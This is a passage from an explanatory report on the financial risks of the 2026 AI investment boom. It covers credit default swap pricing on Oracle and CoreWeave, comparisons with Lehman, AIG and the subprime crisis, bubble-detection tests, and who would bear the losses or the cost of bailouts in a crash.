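By mid-March 2008, the price of the swaps had passed 700 basis points. JPMorgan then bought Bear Stearns with help from the Federal Reserve and took responsibility for its debts, so the bank never defaulted. Investors who had sold their swaps just before the rescue made large profits, but those who waited for a default received no payout. Shareholders got about $10 for shares that had been worth around $170 in early 2007.

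Lehman's spread was also around 700 basis points on Friday 12 September 2008, which implies roughly an 11% chance of default within a year. Lehman filed for bankruptcy the following Monday. Morgan Stanley, another investment bank, had a spread above 1,000 basis points a month later, but it raised money from a Japanese bank and the American government and never defaulted.

Swap prices correctly indicated that all three banks were in serious trouble. They couldn't show which would default, because that depended on decisions that governments and other banks made over a few days. CoreWeave's spread of 1,314 basis points in November 2026 is higher than the 700 at which Lehman failed, but a company can survive with a spread that high. CoreWeave's survival could likewise depend on whether a partner such as Nvidia supports it.

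### The "Big Short" comparison

Blakeley and others have compared the demand for protection against AI companies with the trades in *The Big Short*, Michael Lewis's book about investors who bet against subprime mortgages. Today's trades differ from those in the book in several ways, although two of its main characters, Michael Burry and Steve Eisman, have criticised the AI boom.

#### What the buyers insured

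Burry and Eisman bought protection on slices of mortgage bonds. That protection could pay in full even if most homeowners kept paying their mortgages. Suppose a bond contains $1 billion of mortgages, and one $30 million slice bears the losses between 5% and 8% of the total. If lenders recover half of each bad loan, the slice is worthless once 16% of the loans have defaulted. By contrast, protection on Oracle's debt pays only if Oracle itself defaults.

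Insurance was also much cheaper around 2005. Insuring such a slice cost roughly 2% a year, so a buyer paid about $2 a year for a chance to receive $100. In October 2026, insuring $100 of Oracle's debt cost $3.22 a year and would pay $60 if Oracle defaulted and creditors recovered 40%. The same payout on CoreWeave's debt cost $10.90 a year.

A buyer in 2005 could keep paying for many years while waiting to be proved right, but a buyer of CoreWeave protection in October 2026 would spend the whole $60 in about five and a half years. Burry and Eisman made their fortunes because hardly anyone else saw the risk and protection was cheap. In 2026 many investors had seen the risk, so sellers charged more for protection.

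#### How the borrowers earned money

Subprime borrowers paid their mortgages from their wages, and many couldn't afford the payments for long. A typical loan had a low interest rate for two years and a much higher one afterwards. Borrowers planned to refinance before the rate went up, but that worked only while house prices were rising. When prices stopped rising, borrowers were left with payments they couldn't make.

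The comparison with 2008 fits OpenAI and the suppliers that depend on it better than it fits Alphabet or Meta. OpenAI is the closest equivalent to a subprime borrower, because it needs new money from investors much as the borrower needed the next loan. Alphabet and Meta are in a much better position because they have advertising revenue.

#### How much debt there was and who held it

Americans owed about $1.3 trillion on subprime mortgages in 2007. Between 1 January and 20 October 2026, companies borrowed a little over a third as much for AI. At that rate, AI debt would match that amount in a little over a year.

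Subprime losses spread far beyond the loans themselves. Banks used swaps to create extra securities that copied the performance of existing mortgage bonds, so several investors could lose money on the same mortgage. The insurer AIG had sold so much protection that the government had to rescue it. Swaps on AI companies are far smaller in total and cover only a small part of those companies' debt.

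The crisis was worse because of who owned the debt. Bear Stearns and Lehman had more than $30 of assets for every dollar of their shareholders' money, so a fall of about 3% in those assets' value could ruin them. They also relied on short-term loans, which lenders could refuse to renew. Brunnermeier points out in lecture slides that bubbles built on credit do extra damage because they can weaken the financial system.

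Pension funds and bond funds own much of the AI debt, and they usually borrow far less than Bear Stearns did. If a pension fund loses 3% of its assets, its members are poorer, but it doesn't have to sell everything immediately. Banks and life insurers also hold AI loans, and they can absorb less in losses. A crash in AI debt could cost investors a lot without causing another crisis like 2008, unless the losses were concentrated in institutions that had borrowed heavily.

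### Statistical tests of AI shares

Economists have also tried to detect bubbles from share prices alone. The most common tests look for explosive growth, in which a price rises faster the higher it gets. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a paper on how to judge whether AI is in a bubble, gives the basic equation. Without the terms that account for recent changes, it is:

**change in price = α + β × previous price + random noise**

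The "price" can also be a ratio, such as share price divided by dividends. If β is zero, the next change doesn't depend on how high the ratio already is. If β is 0.02 and α is zero, a ratio of 50 rises by 1 on average in the next period, and a ratio of 100 rises by 2. The test checks whether β is clearly above zero. Newer versions repeat it over many start and end dates, so they can find several bubbles in the same data and estimate when each began.

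The standard test's main weakness is that a company's real prospects can also improve explosively. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated share prices during the spread of a major new technology. Dividend growth sped up for a while and then slowed, and investors valued the shares correctly throughout. The test should have given a false alarm in 5% of these simulations, but it did so in 93% when applied to share prices and in 100% when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

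This happens because investors pay today for growth they expect later. As the years of fast growth approach, the shares gain value faster and faster, even though nobody is overpaying.

Chen and colleagues then removed the part of the Nasdaq's rise that productivity, investment in information technology and patents could explain, and tested the rest for a bubble. They still found one between December 1999 and March 2000, but none in the AI rally of 2020–2025, although Tesla and Apple showed some signs of one when they tested companies separately.

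That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the adjustment treats investment in technology as a reason for shares to be valuable, and critics of the AI boom think much of this investment is a mistake. If high share prices encourage companies to build too many data centres, the test can count the excess as a justification for those prices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and write that the absence of an alarm doesn't prove the absence of speculation. Their data also end before the large increase in spending and borrowing in 2026.

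In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 12 technology and chip companies with a method that allows for share prices becoming more volatile over time, and found widespread signs of a bubble. The signs were strongest for Alphabet and the chipmaker TSMC in the current cycle, and for Nvidia and Tesla earlier. But their method doesn't remove growth that the technology might justify, so it could produce the false alarms that Chen and colleagues describe.

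Nvidia shows how hard the results are to use. Sarkar and Wells date the company's bubble to January through August 2024. Its shares reached $147 that November, up from about $18 at the start of 2023, and by March 2026 it was worth $4.49 trillion. An investor who took the end of the "bubble" as the start of a lasting crash would have missed a large gain.

### False alarms and delays

The best evidence on how often a boom ends in a crash comes from *Bubbles for Fama* (2017), named after Eugene Fama, a Nobel-winning economist who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. Greenwood, Shleifer and You searched American data from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases, and defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from a peak within the next two years.

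Twenty-one of the industries crashed and 19 did not. The table shows how the risk changed with the size of the rise, and compares the American results with those from a sample of other countries that begins in 1985.

| Rise over two years, in total and relative to the market | Share that crashed, United States | Share that crashed, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period, whatever the earlier rise | 14% | 24% |
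| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

A very large rise is therefore a real warning, but an investor who sold every American industry after it doubled would have acted on a false alarm almost half the time. The industries that didn't crash gained another 46% on average over the next two years, while those that did lost 42%, so the average return across all 40 industries was about zero.

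The 80% figure comes from only 15 cases, and many of the 40 overlap. Four were part of the same technology boom in the late 1990s. The true risk could be quite a bit higher or lower than the table shows.

Some features made a crash more likely, including a sudden acceleration in prices, higher volatility and companies selling a lot of new shares. At least the last of these applied to AI in 2026, when SpaceX and Anthropic together raised more than $156 billion in their stock market debuts.

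False alarms are also common when investors judge risk by the price of debt. About nine in ten of the defaults implied by the bond prices of A-rated companies never happened, according to Hull, Predescu and White's figures. For the riskiest companies, the share was only about one in five.

Even correct warnings usually came early. In the 21 American cases that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average and peaked five to six months after the industry first met the definition. Abroad, the averages were 38% and about four months. The delay varied widely. Nine of the 21 American crashes began within three months, but German technology shares kept rising for 23 months after first meeting the definition in March 1998.

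Suppose someone bets against an industry when its shares are at $100, and the price climbs to $130 before falling 40%, to $78. They would eventually gain $22 a share, but would first be down $30. A fund's clients might leave before the price fell, as Tiger's did. Burry began buying protection on mortgage bonds in 2005 and waited about two years for it to pay off, while some of his investors demanded their money back.

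A signal can also come too early to be useful. Sarkar and Wells' test dates the start of the dot-com bubble to April 1995, almost five years before the peak. The Nasdaq was then at about 840 points. At its lowest point after the crash, in October 2002, it was still above 1,100, so someone who sold in April 1995 could never have bought back at a lower price.

Jacobin's first article about Wall Street betting against AI came out in December 2025, about ten months before the Nasdaq's high of 27,600 on 6 October 2026. If that high turns out to be the peak, a ten-month delay would not be unusual. But the index was at 24,187 on 4 December, and a 40% fall from that high would take it to about 16,560.

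## Would the protection hold in a collapse, and who would bear the losses?

In a crash of 40% or more, some AI borrowers would probably default, and whoever had sold protection on their debt would have to pay. Hedging moves a loss to another investor but doesn't remove it, and it fails if that investor can't pay.

### Following one loan

Suppose a bank lends $100 million to a neocloud for a data centre. The bank buys protection on the whole loan from a dealer at another bank, and the dealer buys the same protection from a hedge fund. The neocloud then defaults, and its lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar. The table shows who bears the $60 million loss, excluding premiums.

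| What happens | Bank loses | Dealer loses | Fund loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank bought no protection | $60 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Everyone pays in full | Nothing | Nothing | $60 million |
| The fund can pay only $20 million | Nothing | $40 million | $20 million |
| The fund can pay only $20 million and the dealer only $30 million | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million |

The losses in each row add up to $60 million. In the last row, the bank had hedged its whole loan but still lost half of what it would have lost unhedged. Counterparty risk is the danger that the other side of a contract won't pay.

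Moving a loss can still do a lot of good. If the bank has only $80 million of its own capital, losing $60 million would nearly ruin it. If the hedge fund takes the loss instead, and its clients are 50 pension schemes with equal stakes, each loses $1.2 million.

Swaps can also make the sellers' losses larger than the loss on the loan. If other hedge funds that lent nothing buy $200 million of protection on the same neocloud, sellers owe them another $120 million. That money is a transfer from the sellers to those funds, so the total loss is still $60 million, but the sellers now have to pay $180 million.

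### Who sells protection on AI companies?

Hedge funds, insurers and banks sell default protection, but public data don't show how much each group has sold on AI companies. Many buyers have told reporters why they want the protection, while sellers have said much less.

The potential losses look manageable. ISDA puts the market for swaps on single borrowers at about $9 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg. Gross protection on Oracle was $23.0 billion in March, about a quarter of 1% of that market. Net protection was $6.0 billion, so an Oracle default with a 40% recovery rate would have cost the sellers $3.6 billion. Even if net protection has grown fivefold since then, the cost would be $18 billion, roughly a third of JPMorgan's 2025 profit.

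Those totals don't show how the losses would be divided. A hundred sellers could probably absorb $18 billion between them, but if one hedge fund had sold half the protection, it would owe $9 billion and might fail.

The largest sellers of protection on AI may be chipmakers that issue guarantees outside the swaps market. Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio data centre covers up to $105 billion, about 14 times the combined net swap protection on Oracle, Alphabet and Meta early in the year. Broadcom has guaranteed another $30 billion for Anthropic's chips.

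### How protection can fail

Some investors' protection may not pay out when they need it, because they couldn't easily insure against the failure of the companies they were worried about. Traders worried about OpenAI and Anthropic have bought swaps on their computing suppliers, such as Oracle and Alphabet, 财联社 reports. Suppose an investor owns $50 million of OpenAI shares and buys protection on Alphabet. If OpenAI fails, Alphabet loses both a customer and a competitor, and it can keep paying its lenders from advertising revenue. The investor loses the $50 million and may receive nothing from the swap. Protection on Oracle would probably work better, because Oracle depends far more on OpenAI.

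Even the right contract can fail if the seller owns the same kind of assets as the buyer. Suppose a fund has $500 million of AI shares and bonds and has sold $300 million of protection on each of two neoclouds. If both default and lenders recover 40%, the fund owes $360 million. It could pay that in a calm market, but two neoclouds would be most likely to default during an AI crash. If the fund's assets had halved in value by then, it could pay only about 69 cents of each dollar it owed.

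Bankers call this wrong-way risk. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's financial system, used the term in October 2026 for circular financing, in which AI companies fund their own customers. Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that the IMF reviewed 14 such deals since 2023. Investors, led by hyperscalers, put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI companies, alongside $650 billion of debt. In return, they secured commitments for $1.4 trillion of future revenue. If one of the weaker companies fails, its backers lose both their investment and the orders they expected.

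### AIG in 2008

In 2008 the American insurer AIG couldn't pay what it owed on protection it had sold. At the end of 2007 its Financial Products unit had sold protection on $527 billion of debt. Most of those contracts helped European banks reduce the capital that regulators required, and they caused few losses. The trouble came from $78 billion of protection on bonds backed by mortgages and other loans, many of them subprime. In August 2007 the head of the unit told investors that it was hard to imagine losing even a dollar on such contracts.

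AIG got into trouble before most of the insured bonds had defaulted. Many of its contracts required it to give the buyer collateral (cash or other assets held as security) if the bonds fell in price or rating agencies downgraded AIG. In a simplified example, AIG insures $1 billion of bonds and their price drops to 70 cents on the dollar. AIG then has to hand over $300 million, even if every homeowner behind those bonds is still paying their mortgage.

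On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the rating agencies downgraded AIG. Over the next 15 days its trading unit had to find about $32 billion. AIG had roughly $1 trillion of assets, but most of them belonged to its insurance companies, and regulators wouldn't let it drain those companies to pay the unit's debts. Some of the insurers needed cash too, because AIG had lent out their bonds, invested the money it received in mortgage securities, and now had to give the money back.

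The Federal Reserve agreed on 16 September 2008 to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took a 79.9% stake in the company. The government's commitments to AIG later reached about $182 billion. That autumn, a company financed mainly by the Fed began buying $62 billion of the insured bonds so that AIG could cancel its contracts. Because the government stepped in, the banks that had bought this protection got the full face value of the bonds, counting the collateral they already held.

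AIG alone had sold about 23 times as much protection as existed on Oracle in March 2026, so the swaps on AI companies would have to grow enormously to cause losses on that scale. The episode also shows that a seller's confidence can be weak evidence of safety, since AIG acted as if the bonds were safe even with a great deal of money at stake.

### What has changed since 2008

Regulators have since tried to stop another seller from building up such a position unnoticed. Their rules cover swaps on the broad indices more fully than swaps on single companies such as Oracle.

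| Safeguard in the United States | Main corporate indices | Swaps on single companies |
|---|---|---|
| Central clearing | Compulsory since 2013 | Voluntary as of the end of 2025 |
| Daily collateral | Yes, through the clearing house | Yes, between dealers and most financial firms |
| Reports to regulators | Yes | Since November 2021 |
| Public record of trades | Yes, without names | Since February 2022, without names |

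When a swap is cleared, the buyer and seller each deal with a clearing house instead of with each other. If a seller fails, the clearing house uses that seller's collateral first and then a fund its members paid into. Nearly all CDS trading is in indices, so clearing now covers most of the market. But Congress put swaps on single companies under a different regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had not required them to be cleared by the end of 2025. Dealers clear many of these swaps anyway.

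Daily collateral protects the buyer well when a borrower gets into trouble slowly, but less well when it defaults suddenly. On 4 December 2026, $10 million of protection on Oracle with a yearly premium of 1% was worth about $1.1 million, and a seller under these rules would have posted roughly that much collateral. If Oracle had defaulted the next morning and bondholders had recovered 40%, the seller would have owed $6 million, and the buyer would have had to rely on the seller to pay the $4.9 million not covered by collateral.

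Dealers often ask sellers for extra collateral at the start to cover a jump like that. The rules for American bank dealers require it only from financial clients with more than $8 billion of derivatives, and only above $50 million. Smaller hedge funds negotiate their own terms.

Demands for collateral can also spread from one seller of protection to others. A fund that sold protection on Oracle in October had to post more cash as the spread rose, even though Oracle was still paying its debts. If the fund raised that cash by selling AI bonds, it pushed their prices down, and other sellers of protection then had to post more cash too. AIG's collateral protected the banks that held it, but their demands for it helped bring AIG down.

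The reporting rules have probably helped most. The SEC can look up who has sold protection on Oracle and how much, which nobody could easily do for AIG's contracts in 2007. The rules don't cover guarantees like Nvidia's, which aren't swaps. Investors know about Nvidia's guarantee because the company described it in its accounts.

### What official bodies expect

Official warnings grew stronger during 2026. Economists at the BIS called the risks to financial stability moderate in January. In April the IMF thought a slowdown in AI investment would have a "modest" effect on stability for the time being. By October the IMF listed a fall in AI shares and debt among the three main risks to markets, together with cyberattacks and a sharp rise in government bond yields.

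Borrowing was a large part of the reason. Stan reports that the hyperscalers were issuing 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024. Hedge funds' stock positions and the loans investors take out to buy stocks had together grown to about 15% of advanced economies' GDP.

The Bank of England and the European Central Bank warned in late 2025 that highly valued technology shares could fall sharply. That autumn, market participants surveyed by the Federal Reserve named a change of mood about AI as one of the main risks.

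The banking system as a whole would keep enough capital in the IMF's "AI-led correction scenario", according to World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026). But Vamvakidis and Wu write in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (2026) that under the IMF's adverse scenario, banks with 22% of global banking assets would fall below their regulatory limits, up from 18% a year earlier.

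The 22% is the share of the banking system that would be short of capital, so it can't be converted into a dollar loss. A bank below its minimum capital isn't necessarily bankrupt. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of loans and must have $80 million of capital. If losses leave it with $70 million, it can raise another $10 million from shareholders or reduce its lending to about $875 million. If it reduces lending, a bakery could be refused a loan for a new oven because the bank lost money on a data centre.

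The headline *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026) is much more dramatic than these results support. According to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, a Chinese news report (耿 and 刘, 2026), the IMF's position was that these risks would not necessarily threaten financial stability, but could if weaknesses elsewhere in the system amplified them.

### Who would bear the losses

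#### People with savings

A crash in AI shares would affect most American savers, including those who never chose to invest in AI. Eight large technology companies made up 36% of the S&P 500 in March 2026, and roughly 60% of Americans own shares, according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. Someone with $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund would lose $18,000 if those eight companies halved in value and nothing else changed.

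Americans with a 401(k), a retirement account whose value depends on its investments, would bear such losses directly. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that seven in ten of these accounts lost at least a fifth of their value after the dot-com crash. In a traditional pension scheme, the employer promises a fixed income and normally has to make up any shortfall, so members are safer as long as the employer survives.

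The economist Gita Gopinath, whom Ramzanali cites, estimates that a fall as severe as the dot-com crash could cost American households more than $20 trillion. Wealthy people own most of the shares and would lose the most money, but they account for a lot of consumer spending. If households cut their yearly spending by 3 cents (an invented figure) for every dollar lost, businesses would lose $600 billion in sales a year.

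#### Insurers and private lenders

Vamvakidis and Wu write that pension funds and insurers have put more money into assets that are hard to sell quickly, and that many rely on the same asset managers. If several needed cash at once, they might all try to sell the same assets. A life insurer's shareholders would lose money before its policyholders did, but a big enough loss on data-centre debt could fall on both.

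Private credit funds have another problem because they have promised companies loans on demand. Suppose a fund has promised $1 billion and its borrowers normally use $300 million. In a crisis they might raise that to $800 million because other lenders have stopped lending. The fund would then have to find another $500 million just when its own investors want their money back.

Banks still carry some of that risk. The World Socialist Web Site reports that American banks' loans to hedge funds, private credit firms and similar companies rose 18% in 2026, and that their exposure to private equity and private credit rose 30%. The IMF didn't consider these exposures dangerous by themselves but thought they could cause meaningful losses under severe stress. A bank that sells a data-centre loan to a private credit fund, and also lends the fund the money to buy it, keeps some of the loan's risk.

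#### Workers

Workers have the fewest ways to protect themselves. An electrician who wires data centres can't buy a contract that pays out when construction stops.

Ramzanali describes two possible crashes. In the milder one, as after 2000, most of the damage stays within the technology industry. Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs in that crash, and the United States went into recession in 2001. In the other, lenders that have lost money cut credit to everyone, as in 2008, when nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs and 10 million lost their homes. Ramzanali thinks AI's size and complicated financing could make the second kind possible. The IMF's bank tests suggest the first is more likely, although many businesses outside technology would still suffer if a fifth of the banking system fell short.

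### Bailouts and public data centres

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, then withdrew the idea after a public outcry. Weeks later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies, sees such remarks as a sign that the industry expects to need rescuing. But a government guarantee makes borrowing cheaper even in good times, so a healthy company would want one too.

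The institute argues that Congress should refuse any bailout because rescued companies keep the profits from their risky bets and pass the losses to taxpayers, which encourages others to take the same risks. It also argues that technology companies aren't like banks, whose collapse can stop payments and lending across the economy. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Myers West), the co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Senate banking committee that a bailout was "arguably already underway". Myers West wanted regulators to supervise AI's more opaque financing before a crisis began.

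It is easier to justify rescuing lenders than AI companies. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, its chips would still work, and its creditors could keep renting them out or sell them. But the failure of a large bank or insurer could cut customers off from their money and bring down other firms that relied on its promises. The government rescued AIG because it feared this would happen, a day after it let Lehman go bankrupt. It eventually made a profit of about $23 billion on AIG. Opponents of bailouts can reply that this figure leaves out the risk taxpayers took, and that paying AIG's banks in full taught them to expect a rescue.

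Promising never to rescue anyone may not work either, because investors know that a government can make that promise in a boom and break it in a panic. If they expect Washington to save Oracle, they'll pay less for protection against its default, so a low swap price may partly reflect an expected rescue.

Ramzanali would let the companies fail and have the government turn their abandoned data centres into a public cloud, a computing service for work with public value. The government would also keep funding AI research that companies had dropped. Congress would expand unemployment insurance and create a public jobs programme for digital work. If Congress did give companies financial help, the public should get something in return, such as shares.

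University researchers who can't afford commercial prices could benefit a lot from cheap computing power. But lenders with a claim on the chips would want payment first, and chips lose value much faster than a disused railway. In the earlier example, $1 billion of chips cost $70 million a year to run. If customers would pay more than that, a private buyer would probably want the data centre too. Otherwise, taxpayers would have to cover the difference every year and then decide whether to buy new chips.

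Vamvakidis and Wu favour acting before a crash, partly because governments already have large debts and less money for rescues. They want regulators to limit borrowing in AI and private credit, including by making banks hold more capital against loans to these industries and avoid lending too much to any one of them. Such limits would make a future bailout less likely but make data centres more expensive to finance now. If the AI companies' optimistic forecasts are right, some useful data centres would never be built.
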